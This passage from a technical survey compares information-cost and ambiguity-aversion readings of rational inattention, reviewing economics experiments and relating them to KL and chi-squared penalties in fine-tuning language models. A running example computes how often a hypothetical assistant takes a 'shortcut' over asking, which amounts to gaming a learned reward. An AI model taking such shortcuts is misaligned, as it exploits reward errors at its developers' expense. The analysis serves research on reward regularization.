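Invariance under compression is implausible when some states are hard to tell apart. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (Walker-Jones, 2019) gives the example of a screen showing 100 red and blue balls, of which 40, 49, 51 or 60 are red, with equal probability. The agent can accept a prize that pays y if most balls are blue and −y if most are red, or reject it and get nothing. Under Shannon's cost, the agent accepts with the same probability at 40 red balls as at 49 (0.731 when y = λ = 1), because the payoffs are the same, even though most people would surely find it easier to see that red is the minority at 40.

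Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, group similar states into overlapping neighbourhoods and assign a cost to distinguishing states within each one. Suppose each pair of adjacent states in the ball example forms a neighbourhood, and the cost is a constant times the mutual information within each neighbourhood, weighted by that neighbourhood's probability. If we set the constant so that overall accuracy is still 0.731, the agent accepts with probability 0.797 at 40 red balls and 0.665 at 49. The acceptance probability changes gradually, although the payoff jumps between 49 and 51 red balls.

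When the state varies along a line, the cost becomes an average of Fisher information, which measures how well a signal distinguishes each state from its immediate neighbors. Doubling the precision of a normally distributed signal doubles this cost, whereas mutual information grows only with the logarithm of precision.

The difference matters in models of bank runs and currency attacks. If everyone's behaviour can jump at a threshold, many thresholds can be self-fulfilling. Hébert and Woodford show that their cost leads to a single equilibrium. They also want a cost that summarizes gradual evidence-gathering, in line with psychological research on errors and response times.

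### f-information and the response to stakes

Bloedel and colleagues bring f-divergences into rational inattention by putting another divergence in place of KL. The agent still picks the single default d that makes the average divergence smallest, so the cost is

I_f = min over d of Σ μ(s)·Σ d(a)·f(p(a|s)/d(a))

Once the agent has chosen d, it applies that divergence's reweighting rule in each state. A more general version, in which f can depend on the ratios in all states jointly, also includes every posterior-separable cost. In the simpler version, with at least three states, mutual information is essentially the only posterior-separable cost.

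One motive for using other costs is to allow for inconclusive evidence, such as a medical test that sometimes gives no result. Suppose two states are equally likely, a correct bet pays 2, a wrong one pays 0, a safe option pays 1.5, and λ = 1. An agent with Shannon's cost always takes the safe option, and would always bet if the safe payoff fell below 1.434. With the chi-squared cost, the agent takes the safe option half the time and otherwise bets correctly. It mixes betting with the safe option for any safe payoff between 1.414 and 1.586. Its best default gives the safe option a weight of 0.414, although it takes that option half the time.

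This flexibility makes the theory harder to refute. Bloedel and colleagues show that for a single guessing task, a modeller can choose f to fit any accuracy curve that rises continuously from chance towards certainty. An experimenter can identify f by varying the number of states as well as the reward.

They also show how to read the response to stakes from the conjugate. Let ψ be the conjugate of λ·f, and let R be its second derivative divided by its first. Economists know this ratio as the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, which they use to measure attitudes to risk. For any two actions the agent uses,

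log[p(a)/p(b)] = log[d(a)/d(b)] + ∫ R(t − ν) dt

where the integral runs from U(b) to U(a), and a fixed default p0 can take the place of d. R therefore measures how strongly the agent reacts to a small difference in score. For KL it is 1/λ everywhere. For chi-squared it is 1/(λ·w), so the reaction is weaker among actions whose probability the agent has already raised a lot.

Suppose the assistant has two equally common versions of the shortcut, scoring 3.1 and 2.9. The KL agent favours the better one by odds of 1.22 to 1, and the chi-squared agent by only 1.05 to 1. For two versions of "ask" scoring 0.1 and −0.1, the KL odds are again 1.22 to 1, while the chi-squared odds are 1.26 to 1. The chi-squared agent also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because changing the shortcut's score changes ν, which changes the odds between asking and acting.

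### Inattention or varying tastes

Fosgerau and colleagues use conjugates to connect inattention with random-utility models, in which option i is worth v_i plus noise. Let W(v) be the expected value of the best option. The slope of W with respect to v_i is the probability of choosing option i, and the conjugate of W is the negative of the generalized entropy that matches the noise. They replace Shannon entropy with this generalized entropy in the formula for mutual information, so the information cost is the entropy of the agent's average choices minus the average entropy of its choices in each state. In each state, the inattentive agent chooses exactly like a random-utility agent whose utilities are shifted by amounts that are the same in every state. With Shannon entropy, the shift for option i is λ·log m(i), where m(i) is the option's average choice frequency.

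The version that Fosgerau and colleagues published in 2020 states this equivalence for one given prior, which matters because the shifts depend on the prior. In the guessing problem with r/λ = 3 and Shannon's cost, the two guesses have equal shifts when the states are equally likely. When one state has a prior probability of 0.9, the guess of the other state has a relative shift of −2.79λ, almost as large as the reward. An economist who saw only the second case could mistake this shift for a strong dislike of that guess. Changing the prior would reveal the mistake, since real tastes should stay the same.

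### Reasons to prefer one penalty

On the information-cost reading, the right penalty depends on how the agent gathers information. An agent that draws options from its default at a fixed cost each should quantilize. If the agent has trouble distinguishing similar stimuli, a neighbourhood cost makes sense. One could construct an adversary for that cost too, but distrust of the scores would not explain why it should matter which states look alike. The case for KL depends on the assumption that the agent's real costs are additive.

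On the ambiguity-aversion reading, the choice depends on which errors are plausible. A developer can estimate a reward model's root-mean-square error, ε, on answers drawn from the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, errors of that size can lower a policy's expected reward by at most

ε·√(Σ p(a)²/p0(a))

The sum under the root is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence used here, so this kind of evidence leads naturally to a chi-squared penalty. For ε = 1, the largest possible loss is 1.76 for the assistant's KL policy at λ = 1 and 1.08 for its chi-squared policy. The KL guarantee depends on the average of exp(C/λ). A single large error on a rare answer can dominate that average, and a modest sample can easily miss such an error. A developer who knows only the average harm from default behaviour has a reason to quantilize.

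The ambiguity-aversion explanation is therefore more useful for fine-tuning against a learned reward, and it supports chi-squared or a cap over KL. The information-cost explanation accounts for more of human attention, and it also supports a cost other than KL when some states look alike. KL still has a practical advantage in language models, because a developer who switches to chi-squared has to decide whether to apply it to tokens or to whole answers, and the two choices generally lead to different policies.

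## Choice data that can tell the two explanations apart

An observer who sees only how often an agent takes each option cannot separate what the agent wants from what it has noticed. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) starts from this problem, which Block and Marschak pointed out in 1960. With KL-regularized choice, the observer also cannot separate information costs from distrust of the scores, because both lead to the same probabilities. Separating them requires situations in which they have different consequences.

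### Choosing between menus

De Oliveira, Denti and colleagues (2017), in *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs*, study an agent that chooses a menu of options, can then acquire information, and finally picks an option from the menu. How much the agent values a menu depends on the information cost it expects.

Suppose two coins lie under separate cups, and each is equally likely to show heads or tails. Menu F gives 1 unit of utility for a correct guess about the left coin, and menu G gives the same for the right coin. Looking under either cup reduces utility by 0.3. With either menu, the agent does best to look under the relevant cup, which leaves it with 0.7, compared with an average of 0.5 from guessing without looking.

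Now suppose the agent has to guess both coins, and a fair toss then decides which guess counts. Looking at one coin raises the expected reward by only 0.25, because the guess about that coin may not count. The agent therefore guesses without looking and expects a reward of 0.5. It would give up as much as 0.2 to have the toss first. This preference for an early toss is called aversion to contingent planning. If an agent with this aversion likes two menus equally, it never prefers a late toss between them to having one of them for certain.

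De Oliveira and colleagues remark in a footnote that the reverse attitude describes an agent that acts as if a malevolent Nature chose its information. Suppose looking is free, but Nature picks the one cup that gets lifted. If the agent has menu F, Nature lifts the right cup, and the agent must guess the left coin blind. With a late toss, the agent knows one of the two coins whichever cup Nature lifts, so it wins with probability 0.75.

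| When the agent learns which guess counts | Agent that pays 0.3 per look | Agent whose information Nature picks |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| After guessing | 0.5 | 0.75 |

This Nature controls what the agent learns, whereas the adversary in Ortega and Lee's game lowers the scores. A late toss can also test for distrust of scores. Suppose the assistant that can ask, act or take a shortcut receives two unrelated requests, and a coin tossed after it has responded to both decides which response counts. On the information-cost reading, the toss halves each response's expected score, but each response needs as much deliberation as before. At λ = 1, the probability of "ask" rises from 0.669 to 0.823, and that of the shortcut falls from 0.149 to 0.041. On the ambiguity-aversion reading, an overstated score does harm only if its request counts. The toss therefore halves the possible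 errors along with the rewards, and the policy stays the same.

This makes the toss a better test than a change in the rewards, because the prediction there depended on whether errors grow with the stakes. By duality, the deliberating assistant's choices could still be described as a response to an adversary. But the adversary's subtractions would have to stay just as large when the request was less likely to count, which would be strange if they represented distrust of a score.

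Choices between menus can also show whether information lowers an agent's payoff or is free up to a fixed capacity. An agent that loses 0.3 per look values menu F the same as a sure 0.7. If a late toss decides between the two, it guesses without looking and expects only 0.6. An agent that gets one free look values menu F at 1, and it also values a late toss between menu F and a sure 1 at 1, because it loses nothing if the look is wasted. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that this indifference identifies agents that choose from a fixed set of free information.

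Menu choices also show how large the cost is. If an agent values menu F at 0.7, a look that would bring its expected reward to 1 must have a cost of at least 0.3, since otherwise the agent would value the menu more highly. Halving the reward gives a weaker bound of 0.25. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that the highest such bound over all menus equals the cost, given three standard assumptions: having no information has zero cost, better information never has a lower cost, and the cost is convex. Menu choices cannot refute these assumptions, because any agent of this kind behaves as if its costs satisfied them.

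*Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (De Oliveira and Mensch, 2026) adds conditions that narrow the form of the cost. One is that every menu must have an "ignorance equivalent", an option that is as good as the whole menu and adds no value when included in it. If two states are equally likely, a correct bet earns a reward of 2, and λ = 1, an agent with Shannon's cost values the pair of bets at 1.434, and adding a sure 1.434 doesn't raise that value. In the same setting, an agent with the chi-squared version of f-information values the bets at 1.5, but adding a sure 1.5 raises the value to 1.521, so that cost fails the condition.

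### Choices recorded state by state

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the state and can record how often the agent takes each action in each state. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, give two conditions that hold if and only if some cost of information can explain such data. To test these conditions, the experimenter must know the rewards and the agent's prior.

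- No improving action switches (NIAS): whenever the agent takes an action, no other action would have a higher expected utility, given how often each state holds when it takes that action.
- No improving attention cycles (NIAC): the agent could not raise its total expected utility by exchanging the information it uses in different problems.

The observer sees the agent's actions but not the information behind them. *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (2021), which applies both conditions to image classifiers, treats the actions as a blurred version of the agent's signals. If the agent uses its signals well, the blurring removes nothing that matters for its own decision problem.

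Here is a check with two problems. The states are equally likely in both, and a correct guess pays 1 in problem 1 and 2 in problem 2. The agent is right 73.1% of the time in problem 1 and 88.1% in problem 2, whichever state holds. Each guess is right more than half the time, so switching would not help and NIAS holds. For NIAC, add up the expected rewards:

- with its own information in each problem, 0.731 + 2 × 0.881 = 2.493;
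- with the information exchanged, 0.881 + 2 × 0.731 = 2.343.

The exchange would lower the total, so NIAC also holds. If the two percentages were reversed, so that the agent was more accurate in problem 1, the exchange would raise the total by 0.150 and NIAC would fail.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) restate NIAC as requiring that one can assign a cost to the information in each problem so that the agent never does better with the information from another problem. In the check, the information in problem 2 must cost between 0.150 and 0.300 more than the information in problem 1. Shannon's cost at λ = 1 gives a difference of 0.217, but many other costs would fit too.

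They also describe a weaker condition that lets the weight on rewards relative to costs vary between problems. The reversed data satisfy this condition if information costs at least twice as much in problem 2. NIAC can therefore rule out data only if the cost of information cannot change freely from one problem to the next.

NIAS can fail when the default is fixed. In the earlier guessing problem with a 0.9 prior and a half-and-half default, the KL-regularized agent is right 73.1% of the time in either state. But when it guesses the unlikely state, it is right only 23% of the time, so it would do better to guess the other state. Both readings of the KL penalty lead to this policy, so both predict the failure. NIAS tests for costly learning, which is different from a penalty for leaving a default.

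An agent with a fixed capacity must meet a stricter condition. In each problem, it must do at least as well with the information it used as it would have done with the information it used in any other problem. The agent in the two-problem check fails this condition, because it could have been right 88.1% of the time in problem 1 with the information it used in problem 2.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, used this approach on a neural network that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. They varied the loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes. They found that the network departed systematically from the fixed-capacity model and responded to the changes much like a person who finds learning costly. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper describes the implied cost as a "pseudo-cost" that may not correspond to real resource costs. The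 result therefore supports this description of the network's behaviour, but doesn't show that the network was saving effort.

### Bets on known and unknown odds

Strzalecki points out that measuring the distrust parameter θ of multiplier preferences requires more than bets on unknown odds. An agent with multiplier preferences ranks such bets by the average of −exp(−U/θ) under its best guess of the odds. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer with a more sharply curved utility function would rank them the same way, so these bets alone cannot distinguish distrust of the odds from risk aversion.

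Bets with known odds separate the two explanations. Strzalecki's version of Ellsberg's problem has two urns, one with a known mixture of red and black balls and one with an unknown mixture. Suppose a bet on either urn pays $100 for the right colour. A person who is indifferent between betting on red and on black in the unknown urn has a best guess of one half for the probability of each. The table shows how much the bets are worth to two people.

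| Person | Known urn | Unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| Utility equal to dollars, θ = 122 | $50 | $40 |
| Risk-averse, fully trusts the odds | $40 | $40 |

Strzalecki's procedure first uses the value of the known urn to determine the curvature of the utility function, then uses the value of the unknown urn to determine θ. Objective probabilities are convenient but not essential, since Strzalecki also gives a version with two uncertain sources, one of which the agent distrusts more than the other.

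An agent with information costs but no ambiguity aversion, whose utility equals its dollar winnings, values both bets at $50 if it cannot learn about either urn. If it can inspect a ball before choosing a colour, it may prefer the unknown urn. In Ozbek's example (*Costly learning under ambiguity*, 2025), the unknown urn holds two balls, each equally likely to be black or white. Drawing one ball, noting its colour and putting it back raises the chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4. Inspecting a ball from an urn with known contents would teach the agent nothing. An experimenter who wants to measure distrust should therefore rule out inspection.

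### Agents with both motives

Several recent models combine information costs with ambiguity aversion, so evidence for one motive does not count against the other. In Hansen, Miao and Xing (2025), *Robust inattentive discrete choice*, the agent incurs a penalty of λ per nat of mutual information, while Nature incurs a penalty of θ per nat for distorting the agent's prior towards states in which the agent does badly. The agent's choices then follow Matějka and McKay's formula, with the worst-case prior in place of the agent's best guess.

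Suppose the agent's best estimate is that state A has probability 0.7 and state B has probability 0.3. Guessing the state correctly pays 2, and λ = 1.

| Distrust | Worst-case probability of A | Accuracy when A holds | Accuracy when B holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.960 | 0.697 |
| θ = 1 | 0.604 | 0.928 | 0.808 |

The distrustful agent is better prepared for B. Multiplying the odds of a correct guess in A by the odds in B gives 54.6, or exp(4), in both rows. This product depends only on the reward and λ, so an observer can use it to infer λ however distrustful the agent is, then infer θ by comparing the two accuracies. But an agent that believed A had probability 0.604, and trusted that belief, would make the same choices as the distrustful one. The observer must know the agent's best guess to distinguish the two.

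Hansen, Miao and Xing note that different combinations of λ and θ give the same solution in one of their examples. But they measure the prize in that example relative to λ, so the prize changes along with the coefficients. An observer who knows the size of the prize can still separate λ from θ in the case above.

NIAS and NIAC may hold or fail when the agent distrusts its prior. NIAS holds in both rows of the table. It fails for an agent with a prior of 0.9, a reward of 1, λ = 1 and θ = 0.5, whose guesses of the unlikely state are right only 39% of the time. As θ approaches zero, this agent's choices approach those of the agent with a fixed half-and-half default. A failure of NIAS could therefore come from distrust, a fixed default or plain mistakes.

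Distrust and risk aversion can also have opposite effects when attention is costly. Hansen, Miao and Xing consider three investments in two equally likely states. The first pays 0 or 14, the second pays 7 or 0, and the third always pays 5. At λ = 10, the agent takes the second investment more often as it distrusts its prior more. As its risk aversion increases, it abandons the second investment and eventually takes only the safe one.

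Fabbri (2024), in *Rational Inattention with Ambiguity Aversion*, assumes that the agent has several probability models in mind. It calculates its expected utility under each and averages a concave function of the results, which gives more weight to the bad ones. The choice rule becomes

p(a|s) proportional to m(a)·exp(I(s)·U(a, s)/λ)

where m(a) is again the average choice frequency. The factor I(s) equals 1 without ambiguity aversion. It tends to be higher in states that point to models under which the agent expects to do badly, so the agent pays more attention to those states.

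Ambiguity aversion can lead the agent to behave differently in two states with identical payoffs. Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn with only red balls with probability 1/3, and from an urn with equal numbers of green and purple balls with probability 2/3. The agent can bet on "red or green" or on "purple", and a winning bet pays 1. At λ = 0.5, an agent without ambiguity aversion bets on "red or green" 95.0% of the time, whether the ball is red or green. For an ambiguity-averse agent whose concave function is −exp(−x/0.5), the figures are 93.6% for red and 95.1% for green. The two states differ because a bet on "red or green" can lose in the urn that green balls come from, but not in the urn that red balls come from.

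Such a difference would contradict Shannon's cost combined with expected utility, but an experimenter would need roughly 3,600 trials with each colour to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A neighbourhood cost could also produce the difference if red looked more like purple than green does, so the experimenter would have to vary which urn each colour came from.

Some designs cannot detect ambiguity aversion. In one of Fabbri's examples, the right action in each of two states has a payoff of 2 and the wrong one has a payoff of 1. The agent considers two models that assign different odds to the states, but the states are equally likely on average. At λ = 1, the agent chooses correctly 73.1% of the time however ambiguity-averse it is, because being equally accurate in both states gives it the same expected utility under both models.

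In Ozbek's model, the agent gives up value to learn about the composition of the urn rather than the ball that will be drawn. In the two-ball urn example, the agent wins $100 for naming the correct colour. Suppose it values an expected payment of x dollars under a known composition at √x, averages these values over compositions, and loses 2 units of value for an inspection.

| Available bets | Best plan | Value |
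|---|---|---|
| Black or white | Inspect a ball, then bet on its colour | 6.54 |
| Black, white or a coin flip for $100 | Take the coin flip without inspecting | 7.07 |

The coin flip has a known chance of one half whatever the urn contains, so it protects the agent from ambiguity and makes inspection unnecessary. If the agent valued expected payments at x/10 instead, it would inspect with or without the coin flip.

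The same ambiguity-averse agent can welcome a toss that evens out its payoffs after the draw but dislike one that leaves it unsure which choice matters. Suppose it has to plan its bet before a toss decides whether it may choose a colour or must bet on black. Inspection is then worth only 1.25 to it, down from 2.5, so it no longer inspects.

### Interventions on an AI agent

These results suggest experiments on an AI agent that change one thing at a time. The table gives predictions for an agent with only one of the two motives.

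| Change | Information-cost reading | Ambiguity-aversion reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper thinking, with no new evidence about rewards | Moves further from its default | No change |
| Clearer reward: evidence that the scores are accurate, with the scores unchanged | No change | Moves further from its default |
| Larger stakes | Bolder with a fixed price of information, no change with a fixed budget | Bolder if possible errors have a fixed size, no change if they grow with the rewards |
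| A late toss decides which of two responses counts | Stays closer to its default | No change |
| A free coin flip that evens out uncertain payoffs | Gains nothing from it | Takes it, and may gather less information |

The most useful pair of tests is making thinking easier and making the reward clearer, because the first should affect only agents with information costs and the second only agents averse to ambiguity. An agent with both motives should respond to both. The experimenter has to keep the reward's description equally easy to read, since a clearer description could also save effort. One way is to leave the instructions alone and change only the reported accuracy of the scores in past tasks. The free coin flip cannot replace the clearer-reward test because it tests distrust of the odds, which an agent may have without distrusting its scores.

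A fine-tuned language model may not follow either column, because after training its weights fix the probability of every answer to a given prompt. Faster hardware or a more accurate reward model won't change those probabilities unless the developers retrain the language model. Telling the model that the stakes are high, or that its scores are reliable, changes the prompt and may well change the answer. But the model could have learned that response from examples of how people write about important decisions, without anything in it that corresponds to a new λ.

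## Laboratory experiments on costly attention

A person can look harder when a question is worth more, unlike a language model with fixed weights. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, studied this by showing participants a screen of 100 red and blue balls and asking them to choose between options whose payoffs depended on how many were red. Participants knew in advance how likely each number was, and they had no time limit. Very few counted the balls precisely, and the rest made mistakes that they could have avoided with more effort.

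The participants were students at New York University and Columbia, who answered 50 to 75 questions of each type. At the end, the experimenters paid for the answer to one question drawn at random. In the first two experiments, they paid in points. Each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning a cash prize, so doubling the points doubled the stakes even for someone averse to risk.

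### Adding an option

In the first experiment, 28 people saw screens with either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. They could take a safe option worth 50 points or a second option worth slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. They had little reason to look closely, and when there were 51 red balls they took the second option only 28.3% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This made it worth finding out the number of red balls, and people who found there were 51 did best with the second option. They now chose the second option 55.6% of the time when there were 51 red balls. When there were 49, the rate hardly changed, from 4.8% to 6.6%.

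Matějka and McKay had predicted this kind of spillover for rationally inattentive agents. It is hard to reconcile with random-utility models or signal detection theory, a psychological model in which people receive evidence of fixed quality and then choose as well as they can. In both, a new option can only take choices away from the old ones. The same is true of KL-regularized choice with a fixed default, whether we read the penalty as an information cost or as protection against an adversary. To fit these choices, the default would have to shift towards the second option when the third appears. Only seven people faced each of the four versions of the payoffs, but the second option's share rose in all four.

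### Raising the reward

The second experiment had 52 participants, who again saw 49 or 51 red balls and had to say which. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize. Since only one of 200 questions counted, a correct answer was worth between 1 and 19 cents on average. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest.

Most participants (81%) showed no significant violation of NIAS or NIAC, the two conditions that Caplin and Dean derived for costly learning. Here the conditions require only that people choose each answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and that accuracy never falls as the reward rises. Someone who ignored the reward would also pass, so the result is compatible with costly attention but is not strong evidence for it. The rise in average accuracy is more informative, because accuracy would have stayed the same if capacity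 were fixed.

Under Shannon's cost, the log odds of a correct answer should equal r/λ, so accuracy at one reward determines accuracy at all the others. The table applies this prediction to the group averages.

| Reward in points | Observed accuracy | Accuracy predicted from the first row | Implied λ, in points per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 99.7% | 45 |
| 70 | 72% | 99.99% | 74 |
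| 95 | 75% | 99.9999% | 86 |

The implied price of information rose about twelvefold as the reward rose nineteenfold. In this respect, the group behaved much more as if it had a fixed capacity for information than as if it faced a fixed price for it.

But group averages exaggerate the failure because people differ. Suppose a third of the participants had λ = 1, the rest had λ = 150, and everyone followed Shannon's formula exactly. Average accuracy at the four rewards would then be 67%, 71%, 74% and 77%, which is close to the observed figures. Testing the formula therefore requires data on individuals. Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons between pairs of reward levels for the same person. Accuracy rose significantly less than Shannon's cost predicts in 66 of them, and significantly more in 8. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, reports a less lopsided split between the lowest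 and highest rewards, with accuracy rising too slowly with the reward for 44% of people and too quickly for 19%. A person who barely looks when the reward is 5 points but counts the balls when it is 95 would be in the second group.

Even one person's answers could come from a mix of easy and hard screens, which would flatten the response in the same way. Dean and Neligh think this effect is small, because screens with 100 randomly placed balls should not differ much in difficulty. Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, had already found that people respond less to incentives than Shannon's cost implies.

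The exponential formula with a fixed λ predicts that doubling the reward doubles the log odds of a correct answer. In the group as a whole, the nineteenfold increase in the reward raised the log odds by only 55%, or about 11% per doubling. If the assistant that can ask, act or take a shortcut responded to doubled stakes as this group did, its probability of taking the shortcut would rise from 0.149 to 0.192, rather than to the 0.720 that the formula predicts.

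### Changing the odds

In the third experiment, 54 people could win $10 by correctly judging whether a screen showed 47 or 53 red balls. The probability of 47 was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%. As this probability rose, participants chose 47 more often, both when the screen showed 47 and when it showed 53.

| Probability of 47 | Chose "47" when right | Chose "47" when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
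| 50% | 77% | 29% | 74% |
| 60% | 88% | 38% | 78% |
| 75% | 90% | 40% | 83% |
| 85% | 91% | 51% | 85% |

A KL-regularized agent with a fixed default would have kept the percentages in the first row. At the 85% prior, only 35% of its guesses of 53 would then have been right, so it would have done better to answer 47 instead. About half of the participants' guesses of 53 were right. On average, though, their attention at the 85% prior gained them nothing, since they would also have been right 85% of the time by always answering 47.

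Shannon's cost predicts behavior better when the prior changes than when rewards change. It implies that a person who reaches 70% confidence in an answer at even odds should also reach 70% when the prior is 60%, and should gather no information when the prior exceeds 70%. For each uneven prior, Dean and Neligh identified the people who should have gathered no information because their confidence at even odds was significantly below that prior. Between 33% and 46% of them chose the likelier answer every time, compared with 3% to 14% of the others. This difference is in the predicted direction, but most of the people who should have gathered no information still gathered some. Among people who should have gathered information, confidence differed significantly from its level at even odds in only one of six comparisons.

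### States that look alike

The fourth experiment kept the payoffs the same and varied how easy the screens were to tell apart. The 23 participants earned $10 for saying correctly whether more than 50 balls were red. The number of red balls could take between 8 and 20 equally likely values, depending on the version, centred on the threshold. With 20 values, for example, it ranged from 41 to 60.

Under Shannon's cost, people should be equally accurate at 41 and at 50, because the payoffs are identical. But accuracy rose by about 3.2 percentage points for each ball further from 50. Dean and Neligh found no systematic violation in an earlier version of the experiment, which used stimuli with no natural ordering by similarity. The failure therefore seems to come from perception, which supports an information cost of some kind. Distrust of the stated payoffs would not explain why people made more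 mistakes near 50.

### Costs that fit better

Dean and Neligh tried to fix both failures. For similar states, they used Hébert and Woodford's neighbourhood costs, with an extra cost for telling adjacent numbers apart. For the slow response to rewards, they tried raising mutual information to a power σ and, separately, replacing Shannon entropy with generalized entropy, a family that includes Shannon's measure and has one more parameter.

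Dean's lecture compares the models on the combined data from the second and fourth experiments. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each parameter, so lower values are better.

| Cost function | BIC |
|---|---|
| Shannon | 1,689 |
| Neighbourhoods | 738 |
| Neighbourhoods, with information raised to a power | 447 |
| Neighbourhoods, with generalized entropy | 421 |

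Generalized entropy also ranked first in the 2018 draft, though with different estimates. In the published version, Dean and Neligh (2023) reject costs that are linear in Shannon entropy and conclude that a model with both kinds of flexibility fits best.

The power version shows what has to change in the formula. If I nats cost κ·I^σ, one more nat costs κ·σ·I^(σ−1), so for σ above 1 the price rises as the person learns more. With two equally likely states and log odds x of a correct answer, I is about x²/8 when x is small. Setting x equal to the reward r divided by the price of one more nat gives

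x proportional to r^(1/(2σ−1))

Shannon's cost has σ = 1, and the log odds are proportional to the reward. At the joint estimate of σ = 1.99, the log odds grow roughly with the cube root of the reward, so doubling the reward raises them by about 26%. As σ grows without limit, the log odds stop responding to the reward, as they would with a fixed capacity. A fixed price and a fixed capacity therefore differ in degree, and people seem to fall somewhere between the two.

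*Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* (Caplin, Csaba and colleagues, 2018) estimates attention costs from how accuracy rises with the reward, much as an economist estimates a firm's production costs from the amount it supplies at each price. In the paper's experiment, the estimated costs were highly correlated with the time people took to decide, a measure separate from the choices themselves. People also spent some time on the task when there was no reward.

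That correlation is a good reason to call the cost an attention cost in people. The same reasoning doesn't extend to a KL penalty in a machine, because the penalty applies whether or not deviating from the reference model takes extra computation. If a fine-tuned model's accuracy rose with the reward, as the students' did, we would still need separate evidence that the model was saving computation.

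### Thinking time in online chess

In fast chess, each second a player spends on one move leaves less time for the rest, and a player who runs out of time loses. Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used about 68 million moves from the website Lichess to test whether players divide their time well. A chess engine scored each position, and Howard estimated the chance of winning from that score and the time left on both clocks. This gave the cost of attention, measured as how much losing a second lowers the chance of winning. To find the benefit of spending longer on a move, Howard matched each move with one by the same player, at the same turn and in a similarly good position, in a game with a different time limit.

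If players allocate attention optimally, the last second they spend on a move should raise their chance of winning by as much as having one second less for later moves lowers it. Howard measures attention in seconds rather than nats, so this test does not depend on Shannon's measure. In games of 30 seconds and one minute, the gain was only about half the loss. By a rough calculation, players spent about 40% too long on their moves.

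Howard found that for the weakest fifth of players in the fastest games, an extra second of thinking did three to six times as much harm as good. Among the strongest fifth, the harm and the benefit did not differ significantly at any time limit. The weaker players did speed up when scarcer time made each second more valuable, but not enough. Many of Dean and Neligh's participants similarly responded too little to a change in the reward.

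Lichess also beeps when a player is low on time, which means ten seconds left in a one-minute game. After the beep, players moved faster, and their moves were about 0.37 pawns worse on the engine's scale. Howard argues that moving faster helped them, since they had been too slow, but cannot rule out that some then rushed too much. The data also do not show why players had been slow. They may have misjudged the value of time or been reluctant to commit to a move they did not trust, and the second reason would be closer to the ambiguity-aversion explanation.

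### Whether people know what attention costs them

People can also make attention easier for themselves, for instance by setting reminders. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, tested whether they value such tools correctly. Suppose a person succeeds at a task with probability q, at an attention cost of K(q), and earns r for success. The best they can do is

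V(r) = max over q of { r·q − K(q) }

At the best probability of success q, a small change in effort does not change the value V, so an extra dollar of reward raises V by q. If a tool raises the probability of success from q0 to q1, an extra dollar of reward should raise what the person will pay for the tool by q1 − q0. Any fixed nuisance, such as the annoyance of reminders, does not affect this increase because it does not depend on the reward.

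In one experiment, 2,306 online workers could earn a bonus for completing a survey between two days and six weeks later, and said what they would pay for three reminder emails. In another, 1,465 people judged whether most of the 100 equations on a screen were correct. They said what they would pay for an easier version with either 10 equations or a 95-to-5 split between correct and incorrect equations instead of 60-to-40.

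| Tool | Increase in success rate, in percentage points | Predicted rise in willingness to pay per extra dollar | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders, bonus of $3 or $4 | 29 | $0.29 | $0.07 |
| Reminders, bonus of $11 or $12 | 16 | $0.16 | $0.02 |
| Fewer equations | 19 | $0.19 | $0.10 |
| Clearer split | 26 | $0.26 | −$0.01 |

People undervalued every tool in the table. Bronchetti and colleagues found that people underestimated both the weak and the strong effects of reminders, by about 84%. If people had only been unsure how well reminders work after a particular delay, they should have overestimated the weak effects and underestimated the strong ones.

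The remaining experiment, which came first, took place in an eight-week online coding course with 1,373 students and recent graduates. It compared how much a payment for making a plan increased coding with how much a payment for coding increased planning. If people value planning correctly, the two effects should be equal. In the first week they differed by 1.4 percentage points, which would suggest that people undervalue planning, but the standard error was 1.9 points, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether they do.

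These results are a problem for the method de Oliveira and colleagues proposed for measuring information costs from choices between menus. The method assumes that people foresee how much attention each menu will require. A person who underestimates how much a reminder helps will pay too little for it, so an economist who relies on that price will infer the wrong information cost.

They also bear on Maćkowiak and colleagues' argument that repetition teaches people what deserves attention. The behavior of Howard's strongest players fits that argument, although they differ from the weakest in more than practice. The equation task is evidence against it, because when participants repeated the task, their willingness to pay for fewer equations rose by only $0.03 per extra dollar, down from $0.10 the first time. The decline was concentrated among people who had learned from feedback that they did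 at least as well on the long version as on the short one. They seem to have inferred too much from a few lucky answers.

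## Laboratory experiments on ambiguity and deliberate randomizing

In the attention experiments, people's answers varied because looking closely took effort. Someone who could see the right answer at once would have had no reason to vary. An ambiguity-averse person, however, may want to randomize, because a coin flip can protect against unknown odds, depending on whether the coin lands before or after the uncertain event is settled.

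### Before or after Nature moves

Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a bet on the right colour pays 1. With θ = 1 and a best guess of one half for each colour, an agent with multiplier preferences values a bet on either colour at 0.380. In 1961 Howard Raiffa objected that such an agent could toss a fair coin and bet on red after heads and black after tails. The chance of winning is then one half whichever colour is drawn, as it would be with an urn known to hold equal numbers of each.

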